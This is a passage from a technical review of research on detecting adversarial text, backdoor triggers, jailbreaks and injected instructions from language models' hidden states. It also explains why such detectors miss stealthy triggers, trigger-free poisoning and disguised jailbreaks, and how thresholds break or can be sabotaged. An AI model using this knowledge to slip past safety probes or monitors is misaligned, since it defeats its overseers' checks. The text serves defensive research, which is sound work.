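Xie and colleagues also trained a probe on individual token states from BERT to find the altered words. It scored an F1 of 0.74, averaged over altered and unaltered tokens, while random guessing scored 0.53. In a film review, an attack changed "Vile and tacky" to "Hateful and dorky", and the probe flagged all three words. It probably flagged the unaltered "and" because self-attention mixes information from surrounding words into each token's state.

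A probe can use attention patterns as well as hidden states. *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (Biju, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) built features from the attention heads that matter for each input. The detector improved on the best earlier accuracy by more than 7.5% on BERT, with ten datasets and 11 types of attack. It also worked with fairly small sets of attacked examples, which would help with encoder-decoder models because researchers have few ready-made collections of attacks on them.

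### Few direct tests on encoder-decoders

There is very little direct evidence from trained probes on encoder-decoder models. Most of it comes from tests by Chen and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, whose teams overlap. These tests cover seven models but only one attack goal, making the model generate longer output. There seem to be no comparable tests of probes against meaning-changing synonyms or injected instructions on T5, BART, mBART or T5Gemma.

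Research on CodeT5 and its relatives, including *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) and *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), is about detecting poisoned training data, which is a different problem from detecting adversarial text. The gap is probably due in part to the shift to decoder-only models. According to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), that shift has left encoder-decoders largely confined to the T5 family.

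No published study appears to compare how well the encoder and decoder states of the same model reveal an attack. A fair comparison would train identical probes on both, using the same attacked sentences and data split. For attacks that slow the model down, the decoder probe should use only decoder states from the first few output steps. Otherwise it could detect the attack from output length alone.

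Altered text might also become harder to detect from encoder states as translators improve. *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2018) trains a discriminator, essentially a probe, to distinguish the encoder states of original and altered sentences. It trains the encoder at the same time to make those states indistinguishable, so that the decoder can translate both sentences equally well. If this works, a detector that reads the encoder will have few differences to detect, but the edits it misses should also do less damage.

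## Finding backdoor triggers in encoder and decoder states

A backdoor trigger is a planted pattern that makes a model misbehave. Training a probe to find one is hard because the model's owner doesn't know which training examples contain it. But the owner may still have the training set, and the hidden states of the poisoned examples should have something in common.

The decoder receives the input only through the encoder's states, so a trigger can change the output only if it changes those states. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) argues that training also amplifies this change, because the trigger alone can predict the attacker's output. There is therefore good reason to expect a trace of the trigger in the states, but it may be small, and averaging over tokens may erase it.

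### The spectral signature algorithm

Tran and colleagues designed their algorithm to clean a training set of images. It has five steps:

1. Train the model on the suspect data and save one vector $z_i$ for each example.
2. Subtract the mean vector $\bar{z}$ from each of them.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular direction of the matrix that has these vectors as rows, and it is the same as the first principal component in PCA.
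4. Give each example the score $s_i = ((z_i - \bar{z}) \cdot v)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose a training set has four clean examples and one poisoned example, at $(6,6)$. The mean of the five vectors is $(2,2)$, and the centred vectors vary most along the diagonal, so $v$ is about $(0.71, 0.71)$.

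| Example | Vector | Minus the mean | Projection onto $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| Clean | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| Clean | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 32 |

With one poisoned example expected, the algorithm removes 1.5 examples, which rounds down to the one at $(6,6)$.

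The algorithm worked very well on small photographs. In eight of their reported attacks, Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, and the removal step left between zero and seven of them. Networks trained on the cleaned data responded to the trigger about as rarely as networks trained without poisoned images. The same steps did not work on raw pixels, so the trace seems to come from what the network learns.

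The algorithm depends on the trigger causing more variation than anything else in the data. If the average clean and poisoned vectors are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned, the gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in its direction. For $\Delta = 10$, that is 4.75 at 5% poisoning and 0.99 at 1%. Suppose the vectors otherwise have a variance of 1 in this direction and 3 in another direction that reflects subject matter. At 5% poisoning, the variance in the trigger's direction is 5.75, which is the largest. At 1% it is 1.99, so the algorithm ranks the examples by subject matter and misses the trigger.

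### Encoder outputs and context vectors

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) adapted the algorithm to encoder-decoder models that predict a function's name from its body. They tested two models, neither a Transformer. The first is a recurrent network that reads the code token by token and uses the encoder's final state as its encoder output. The second, code2seq, separately encodes paths through the program's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and averages the results to produce its encoder output.

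The triggers were pieces of dead code, which never runs and so doesn't change the program's behaviour. A fixed trigger was identical in every poisoned example, while a varied trigger was drawn at random from a small grammar. The backdoor made the model either predict one particular name for every triggered function or put the word "new" before the correct name. Backdoors of the first kind worked on at least 93% of triggered inputs, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The second kind was harder to plant and worked on 17% to 70% of them, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

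Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that one direction was often not enough, so they scored each example by the length of its projection onto the ten directions with the most variance. This helps when a varied trigger shifts the states in several directions, or when the trigger's direction is not the top one.

Context vectors need different handling because each input has one for every output token. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi computed the mean and the top directions from the context vectors of all the examples together, then gave each example the score of its most suspicious context vector. With a single direction, the score is

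$$s_i = \max_t\ \big((c_{i,t} - \bar{c}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the context vector of example $i$ at output step $t$. Suppose a three-token name has context vectors with projections of 1, 1 and 7, because the decoder attends to the trigger only at the last step. The maximum gives a score of 49, whereas averaging the vectors first would give 9.

Longer outputs have more chances of a high score and more influence on the mean and the directions. This matters little for function names, which are only a few tokens long, but could cause false alarms for summaries or translations.

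The table shows the share of poisoned examples removed from a dataset of about half a million Java functions.

| Planted output | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Recurrent: encoder | Recurrent: context | code2seq: encoder | code2seq: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name | Fixed | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 64.5% |
| One name | Fixed | 5% | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 96.9% |
| One name | Varied | 1% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 34.2% |
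| One name | Varied | 5% | 99.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 96.0% |
| "new" + correct name | Fixed | 5% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 12.9% | 96.7% |
| "new" + correct name | Fixed | 10% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 31.9% | 97.7% |
| "new" + correct name | Varied | 5% | 98.6% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 93.0% |
| "new" + correct name | Varied | 10% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 27.1% | 97.6% |

Removing the same number of examples at random would catch 1.5%, 7.5% and 15% of the poison at the three poisoning rates, so code2seq's encoder output is close to useless at 1% and 5%. For the recurrent model, the encoder output usually works better than the context vectors, though each fails badly at least once. On Python functions, the encoder output caught at least 99.8% of the poison in all eight tests, while the context vectors caught between 36% and 100%.

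Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attribute the failure on code2seq to its encoder output being a simple average. The trigger affects only some of the paths. Averaging dilutes these, but the decoder's attention can concentrate on them. The comparison therefore partly reflects differences in pooling, since "encoder output" means an average in code2seq and a final state in the other model. A Transformer encoder such as T5's may fall in between, because self-attention spreads information about the trigger to other tokens before any averaging.

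Removing most of the poisoned examples may not be enough to disable a backdoor. In the code2seq test with one planted name, a varied trigger and 5% poisoning, the algorithm removed 96.0% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor still worked on 31.6% of triggered inputs after retraining. About 1,000 of the roughly 26,000 poisoned examples were left in the training set.

### Weaker traces in later code models

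*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested 252 combinations of attack and detector settings, using states from the encoder-only CodeBERT and the encoder-decoder CodeT5. The task was to describe a Python function in a sentence. At 1% poisoning, the backdoor still worked 98% of the time on average after cleaning with one to three directions, but only 11% after cleaning with ten or more. This fits the variance argument, since a rare trigger is unlikely to dominate the top few directions. At 5% and 10% poisoning, using fewer directions worked slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

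The best settings sometimes worked far better than the usual ones. Against a varied trigger at 5% poisoning, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time with the best. However, finding the best settings required retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a real defender doesn't know. The share of poison caught was a poor predictor of the defence's actual success, with a rank correlation of only 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, at 0.76, but calculating either share requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

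Less conspicuous triggers can be much harder to find. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked three models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, and ran the spectral signature algorithm on CodeBERT's encoder states. With 5% of examples poisoned, the algorithm caught about 95% of the conspicuous triggers in the function-description task, but only 1.4% of the less conspicuous ones. Random removal would have caught 5%, so the algorithm rated these poisoned examples as less suspicious than typical clean ones. When the task was to predict function names, it caught 30% of the less conspicuous triggers.

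*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports a better result for the same type of trigger. At 5% poisoning, cleaning with the usual settings stopped the backdoor completely. The results may differ because these settings use ten directions, while Yang and colleagues used one to three. Inconspicuous triggers may also need more surviving poisoned examples to work. Neither explanation clearly accounts for such a large disagreement.

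Results on CodeT5 are discouraging. In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used backdoors legitimately, to mark training data so that owners can recognise a stolen model. With 5% of the data marked, only 4% to 9% of the examples that the algorithm removed from one function-description dataset carried a mark, close to the 5% expected by chance. Their own marks still produced the planted output 96% of the time. A backdoor can therefore work reliably and go undetected by this algorithm, presumably because other differences between programs cause more variation than the backdoor does.

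An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* covers attacks that replace safe code with vulnerable code in the training outputs and leave the written requests unchanged. The encoder reads only the request, so it has no unusual input to represent. The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, using CodeT5+ with 20% of the data poisoned. Half of the examples the method flagged were clean, and it missed three quarters of the poisoned ones. A scanner that searched the code for known security flaws reached an F1 score of 0.70.

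### From code to prose

The algorithm works on vectors, so it can be applied to a translator or summariser without changing the mathematics, but it is less clear that the trigger would stand out. The image version examines one class at a time, which removes much of the ordinary variation. Models that generate prose have no such classes, and their training texts may cover topics as different as football and contract law. Dead code also has no exact equivalent in prose, where readers can see an added sentence and it may change the meaning.

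Related methods have had mixed results on prose. One, CUBE, groups the hidden states of training texts into clusters and treats small, compact clusters as poisoned. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested it on question-answering data with Vicuna-7B, a decoder-only model, and found that it mislabelled many clean examples. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses CUBE to select suspicious texts but does not measure how many of the selections are correct.

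For translation and dialogue, *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) proposes a test that estimates how probable the input is given the output, without using hidden states. For example, if a translator turns a sentence about a court case into an unrelated insult, the original sentence is very improbable given the insult. The test should work best when the planted output has little to do with the input, and less well when the backdoor changes only one name or number.

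### From a training set to one live input

Spectral signatures need more than one input, because the mean of a single vector is the vector itself and subtracting it leaves zero. Using a collection of clean texts does not solve the problem, because its top directions show how clean texts normally differ, and the trigger may shift the states in a direction where the states of clean texts hardly vary.

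The Mahalanobis score is more suitable when a clean collection is available. The four clean points in the earlier example are centred at $(1,1)$, with a variance of 0.5 in each coordinate and no correlation. Each has a score of 2, while a live input at $(6,6)$ has a score of $25/0.5 + 25/0.5 = 100$.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, built a detector called DAN on this idea and tested it on backdoored BERT classifiers, which are encoder-only. DAN needs a small set of clean texts but no examples of the trigger. It computes a text's distance from the clean texts at each of the 12 layers, subtracts the layer's average clean score, divides by the standard deviation, and keeps the highest result.

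Checking every layer was important. For one of the six attacks on a classifier of film-review sentences, the AUROC was 0.99 at the sixth layer but 0.52 at the last. For another, it was 1.00 at the first layer and 0.86 at the last. The last layer may be less reliable because a successful backdoor moves the text towards the target class, where it can resemble genuine members. Across the six attacks, DAN missed an average of 0.5% of triggered sentences and flagged 6.0% of clean ones, counting only those that the classifier gave the attacker's target label. It was less reliable on Twitter messages, where it missed 30% of triggered texts in one attack.

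An encoder-decoder version could apply the same method to each encoder layer before generation starts. It could also compare the context vector at each output step with those from clean texts, and keep the highest score. The clean texts would need outputs of similar length. It might still miss the inconspicuous triggers that spectral signatures failed to detect.

A detector can also look for the trigger by deleting parts of the input. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) removes lines from a program and looks for a deletion that changes the model's output unusually. It tested five models, including the encoder-decoders CodeT5, PLBART and BART, and reached an average F1 of 0.775 without reading any hidden states. The method must run the model several times for each input, whereas DAN needs only one run.

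## Signals in the prompt and signals during generation

A detector that reads only the input can reject a text before the model writes anything. Some manipulations may be hard to see at that stage and become obvious only as the model writes its answer. Most recent work on this question is about jailbreak attacks on chat models.

### Prompt states and encoder states

Most chat models are decoder-only. Their prompt states have the same role as encoder states, because they represent the input and exist before the model generates the first word of its answer. However, each token's state in a decoder-only model depends only on the text up to that point. If an attacker adds an instruction to the end of a document, the states of the earlier tokens stay the same, whereas in an encoder they can all change.

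Detectors for chat models often read the hidden state of the last prompt token, which the model also uses to choose the first word of its answer. An encoder-decoder chooses that word using the decoder's state at the start marker. Results for the last prompt token in chat models may therefore apply as much to this first decoder state as to the encoder.

### Jailbreaks that look ordinary until the answer begins

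*TrajGuard* fits one Gaussian to the prompt states of 8,000 benign instructions and another to those of 10,000 openly harmful ones. Its detector scores each hidden state by subtracting the state's Mahalanobis distance from the harmful centre from its distance from the benign centre. A positive score means that the state is closer to the harmful instructions. For example, a state at distance 9 from the benign centre and 6 from the harmful centre scores 3.

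At the end of the prompt, successful jailbreaks often scored about the same as benign prompts. The jailbreaks' average score rose as the model wrote its answer, crossing the alarm threshold almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. The detector smooths the score over eight tokens and raises an alarm when it stays high for three consecutive steps. Depending on the attack, the alarm came after 18 to 86 tokens on average, which can be several sentences into a harmful answer.

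An alarm only pauses the model, which then judges whether its partial answer is harmful. Across the models tested, the complete system lowered the average success rate of 12 attack methods from 52–75% to 2–10%. The second check is needed to limit false positives, whose rate rose by 18.4 percentage points without it and by 1 point with it. The alarm threshold was meant to flag at most 0.5% of benign prompts, but more than half of the test prompts were harmless ones chosen to resemble dangerous requests.

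*TrajGuard* provides weaker evidence that jailbreak prompts look benign than that its system works. For the prompts, it gives only plots and average curves, with no AUROC for the prompt states. Other plots in the paper show a clear shift between benign and attack inputs in the middle and late layers, so a trained probe might have caught many of these jailbreaks before the model began to answer.

The tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The full set of prompt states therefore determines the answer, so generation adds no information about the attack. It can, however, make existing information much easier for a simple detector to find.

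The detector is partly responding to the harmful text itself. Once a model has written half of a dangerous recipe, its hidden states reflect that recipe, and a filter that reads the words might catch it too. The timing of such checks still matters. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) found that checking partial answers during generation worked much better than checking only the complete answer.

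### Probes that flag prompts before generation

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained small neural networks on the last prompt token's state at each layer of several chat models. They combined five to eight layers into one detector, called Sentinel, which reached up to 99% accuracy before the model generated anything. Disguising harmful prompts reduced the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. According to the researchers, jailbreaks often succeed even though the prompt states still contain a sign of harm.

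The training data makes the 99% less impressive. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of explicit images, and the benign ones were 1,000 generated sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life. A probe can separate the two sets by subject without learning anything about attacks. Three of the test benchmarks contain harmful prompts that are meant mainly for image generators and resemble the training captions. Sentinel scored between 88% and over 99% on these benchmarks, with no false positives.

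Sentinel did much worse on Labelled, a mixture of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. The AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the model. Accuracy was about 84%, but about 84% of the texts are harmful, so flagging every text would have been as accurate. The published precision and recall imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the benign texts. It also flagged 91% of the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, which is hard to interpret without a false positive rate on similar benign prompts.

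Other probes also respond to subject matter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a middle-layer probe that separated harmful from benign prompts in one benchmark with an AUROC of 0.933, but also separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.792. An early-layer probe scored 0.643 on the first task and 0.866 on the second, so it was better at telling the harmless collections apart than at detecting harm. The middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts at a threshold that flagged 1.8% of the texts used to set it.

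*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found that jailbreak and benign prompts formed separate clusters in many kinds of model, including base models, a chat model with its safety training disabled, and Mamba2, which processes text without attention. Base models have no safety training, so the separation there probably comes from the prompts' wording, length or format. That separation could still help a detector, as long as benign prompts in real use don't share those features.

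### How far the two findings conflict

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they measured different things.

| | *TrajGuard* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts used to fit the detector | Openly harmful instructions | Captions of explicit images |
| Benign texts used to fit the detector | Ordinary instructions | Sentences about home life |
| Attacks in the tests | Jailbreaks | Mostly disguised prompts for images, plus jailbreaks |
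| Method | Distance from two centres | Trained neural network |
| Layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 24 to 27 in the main plots | 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 |
| Evidence about prompts | Plots and average curves | Accuracy and AUROC |

A trained probe can separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones even when the two groups overlap in their distance from two centres, especially if the probe reads different layers. Liu and colleagues also found that probes in early layers of this model detected harmful prompts that began with a disclaimer, while probes in later layers often missed them. Plots of layers 24 to 27 could therefore miss a signal in earlier layers.

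The results are mostly compatible, but the papers disagree in their broader claims. *TrajGuard* calls detection from inputs alone inherently fragile, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard. To settle this, researchers would need to compare the AUROC at the end of the prompt with the AUROC during generation, using the same jailbreaks and difficult benign prompts. Prompt states probably contain a useful signal, but the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well it works on jailbreaks.

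### Attempts and successes

Detecting a jailbreak attempt is different from predicting whether it will succeed. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) labels each prompt as a jailbreak attempt or a benign instruction and does not check whether the model would comply. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods and, without using benign prompts, trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed.

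Detecting attempts and predicting which ones will succeed can require very different decisions. On Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median method in this collection succeeded 4% of the time. Given 1,000 attempts at that rate, a perfect detector of attempts would flag all of them, while a perfect predictor of success would flag 40.

The probes' input was the last prompt token's hidden state, averaged over all layers. When the data had equal numbers of successes and failures and every method appeared in both the training and test sets, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two.

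Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was 74% to 79% for Ministral-8B, depending on the type of probe, but only 41% to 64% for the other four models.

Some of the probes may have done worse than a rule that always predicts failure. No method succeeded more than about 14% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B. If the test sets kept that natural mix of successes and failures, as their size suggests, the rule would have been right at least 86% of the time, while the probes averaged between 55% and 64%.

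Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. Their probes may also have learned to recognise the jailbreak methods. Suppose method A succeeds on 90% of requests and method B on 10%. A probe that only identifies the method can predict success for A and failure for B, and it will be right 90% of the time without detecting what makes a particular attempt succeed. It would then have no basis for predicting whether a third method will work.

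But method recognition can't be the full explanation. When the researchers shifted the models' hidden states towards what a nonlinear probe associated with failed jailbreaks, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21% to about 5%. Shifting them the other way raised compliance to 41%. The probe had therefore detected something that affects whether a model complies, even though it predicted poorly on new jailbreak methods.

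### Answers that exist only as blanks

Diffusion language models allow a more direct comparison between the input and the answer as it forms. Such a model starts with the prompt followed by mask tokens, then fills in the masks over many steps. Each token can attend to the whole sequence, so the hidden states at the masked positions depend on the prompt before the model has chosen any words.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained one linear probe on the average state of the prompt tokens and another on the average state of the masks. For the first probe, the model read the prompt without any masks attached. The training set had 1,024 plain harmful requests and 1,024 benign ones, but no jailbreaks. A combined detector takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.2 and 0.9 average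 0.55, so the detector rejects the prompt.

The table shows the share of attacks that got past each detector and produced a harmful answer from LLaDA-8B. PAIR and ReNeLLM are general jailbreak methods, and DIJA is specific to diffusion models.

| Attack | No detector | Prompt states | Mask states | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 13.9% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| PAIR | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
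| ReNeLLM | 100% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| DIJA | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 63.3% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% |

The two probes perform equally well on average only when DIJA is included. Without it, 4.8% of attacks get past the prompt probe and 12.2% get past the mask probe. The combined detector still does better than either, missing 2.7%. On harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the prompt probe did not increase refusals, which rose from 12.2% with no detector to 15.6% with the combined detector and 20.0% with the mask probe.

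The prompt probe worked less well when the prompt tokens could also attend to the masks, and the average attack success rate rose from 11.3% to 17.6%. Standard encoders avoid this problem because their tokens never attend to the output.

Detectors trained on plain requests did not always catch jailbreaks. On another diffusion model, Dream-7B, 87% of ReNeLLM attacks still succeeded against the combined detector. Results from diffusion models may also not carry over to models that generate text from left to right. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* found that how a model generates its answer plays a central role in its safety behaviour, separately from its learned representations.

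### What this predicts for an encoder-decoder

An encoder resembles the diffusion model processing the prompt alone, since every input token can attend to all the others and no output is present. The closest equivalent of the masks is the decoder's state at the start token. This state includes information from the whole input through cross-attention, but the model has not yet generated any output.

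Encoder states should therefore be good for detecting attempted attacks, at least when the attack makes the text read differently. For example, an instruction in the middle of a news story stands out whether or not the model follows it. Decoder states should be better for detecting how the model responds. If a translation model translates the instruction into German, its decoder states should look like those of any other translation, but if it obeys the instruction, they should start to look different, perhaps as early as the start marker.

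The decoder's advantage may be smaller for attacks on translation than for jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks all end in harmful text, which gives a detector a common region of hidden states to look for, but translation errors share no such region. When a synonym attack makes a translator leave out the word "unluckily", the result is an ordinary, fluent sentence, and its decoder states may look normal throughout. Injected instructions and attacks that prolong the output should be easier to detect because they change what the decoder is doing.

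Averaging token states should also work better in an encoder than in a decoder-only model. Liu and colleagues found that averaging gave only 33% accuracy on one benchmark, about 60 points lower than the last token alone gave. That is worse than guessing, so dilution of the signal is unlikely to be the only cause. Hazimeh and colleagues used averages successfully in models where each token's state draws on the text both before and after it.

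### An experiment to test the prediction

The experiment needs a translator that sometimes follows injected instructions and sometimes translates them, such as an instruction-tuned T5Gemma. Researchers would train one probe on encoder states to detect attempts and another on decoder states to detect successes. If the prediction is right, their scores should follow this pattern:

| Input and result | Encoder probe | Decoder probe |
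|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article, translated | Low | Low |
| Recipe full of harmless instructions, translated | Low | Low |
| Injected instruction, translated | High | Low |
| Injected instruction, obeyed | High | High |

The recipe is a control for a problem that may have affected Sentinel, which is detecting instructions in general rather than attacks. The encoder probe has the same problem if it gives recipes a high score.

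To compare the two halves of the model fairly, the researchers should also use each probe to detect both attempts and successes. They should read the decoder at the start marker, after five output tokens and after twenty. This would show how much of the signal exists before the first word and how much appears only as the model generates the translation.

Researchers should test how well a probe predicts an attack's success within each attack method, by comparing attempts that worked with attempts that failed. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognising the more effective methods. At a success rate of 4%, 1,000 attempts would provide only 40 successes, so methods that work about half the time are more useful. Researchers should also leave each method out of training in turn and test the probe on it.

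Two more controls would help explain a good decoder result. Comparing the result with that of a classifier that uses only the input and output text would show whether hidden states improve detection. The researchers could also feed the decoder the same correct translation for an article with and without the injected instruction. Any difference in the decoder states would then have to come from the input, because the output words would be identical.

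If the encoder probe identified successful attacks by unfamiliar methods as accurately as the decoder probe did, the prediction would be wrong and there would be little reason to wait for the output. If the attacks could be identified only from later decoder states, a system would have to hold back the first part of every translation until the detector had checked it.

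## How reliable a detector is in use

Experiments usually test a detector on similar numbers of benign and attacked texts from known collections. A detector that does well in these tests can be useless in practice, where attacks are rare, benign texts are more varied, and some attackers know about the detector.

### From a score to a decision

Researchers usually choose a threshold by first deciding on a false positive rate. They score benign texts that were not used to fit the detector, then set the threshold so that only the chosen share of those texts scores at or above it. With 1,000 benign texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. They then apply the threshold to new texts and measure the share of attacks it catches.

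A threshold set this way depends on a few texts. With 1,000 benign texts, the true false positive rate can by chance be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.3%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still catch few attacks at a low false positive rate. For example, if every attack gets the same score, and that score is higher than 94% of the benign scores, the AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that flags 5% of benign texts is above the attacks' score, so the detector catches none of them.

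Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tested jailbreak detectors on four decoder-only chat models. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with benign and malicious examples at several layers. On Llama-2, its AUROC for one family of jailbreaks was 0.942, yet it caught only 11% of them at a target false positive rate of 5%. If the benign and jailbreak scores had followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant catching 72%. The jailbreaks' scores were bunched just below the threshold, so raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% caught them all. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918 and the detector caught one attack in 500.

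At a 1% target, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks, averaged over 12 families. MTK had the highest average AUROC, 0.962 on Llama-3, but caught only 17% of attacks on that model.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of benign texts. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 benign texts. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real.

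In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the detector catches a share $r$ of them, and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Half of the alarms are real when $f = \pi r/(1-\pi)$. In this example, $f$ is about 0.095%, or one false alarm per 1,050 benign texts. The table uses a 95% detection rate for every false-alarm rate, although a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer attacks.

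| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

To be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.095%, researchers would need to test it on about 3,150 benign texts and see no false alarms. A single test set in Chen and colleagues' work on attacks that slow down translators had about 200 benign sentences. If a detector raised no false alarms on 200 sentences, its false positive rate could still be 1.5%.

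A 2% chance of an attack is a poor reason to block someone's translation, but it may justify a slower second check. If that check dismisses 98% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, the share of alarms that are real rises from 2% to 46%.

### Thresholds that stop fitting

A threshold can fail because the benign texts used to set it differ from those in real use. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false positives, then tried them on prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of one set of these prompts, depending on the model. This is partly because MTK's own benign examples included prompts from the curated collection, so similar prompts scored low.

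Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced false positives, but it also made the detector miss many more attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's false positive rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and the average share of attacks it caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

*SALLIE* had a similar problem with a much stricter target. Its detector finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among stored hidden states and counts how many are attacks. The researchers tuned it for three decoder-only models that also accept images, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 0.1% on the tuning data. The table shows the results on new text prompts, 600 benign and 913 attacks. The time is for a 1,000-token prompt.

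| Model | False positive rate | Attacks missed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 6.0% | 23.2% | 0.22 s |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 34.3% | 0.71 s |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.26 s |

The detector missed its target on all three models, by a factor of 60 on Gemma-3. Nearly all the benign text prompts in the tuning data were exam questions, while the test prompts came from other sources. On Gemma-3, the detector flagged 11% of clean prompts from a general instruction collection and none of those based on hotel reviews.

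The detector is fast because it needs only one pass through the model and generates no text. On Gemma-3, detection takes 0.22 seconds. The pass accounts for 0.17 of those seconds, and answering the prompt requires that pass anyway. A rival method that generates eight answers per prompt took about 13 seconds.

Recalibration can help a lot. When the researchers moved the detector to Gemma-4 with its old settings, its F1 score on text was 0.62. Adjusting only the threshold raised it to 0.79. The same adjustment did not help on every model, and on SmolVLM2 no threshold for text met the target, even on the tuning data.

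Updating the model can also change the false positive rate that a threshold gives. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold for 1% false positives, and then replaced the decoder-only model with a related version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test, the false positive rate fell by more than 90%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%.

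The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so checking it alone after an update would have missed all of these failures. If an update adds 2 to every score, for example, the ranking of attacks and benign texts stays the same, but many more benign texts cross the threshold.

The repair is to score the stored benign texts with the new model and reset the threshold. In the nine tests from the first part of the study, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. The stored texts need protection from tampering, though. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with chosen harmful prompts, the detector caught less than 2% of harmful prompts at the new thresholds.

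### Shortcuts that inflate results

A detector can score well on a test by recognising something that accompanies the attacks in that test. Length is the most obvious example, since many attacks add text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, inserted malicious instructions into the text that a web-browsing agent reads. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a decoder-only model that also takes images. Probes on its hidden states had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771 for two kinds of insertion. A classifier that used only step numbers, prompt length and the change in length from the clean version scored 1.000 on both.

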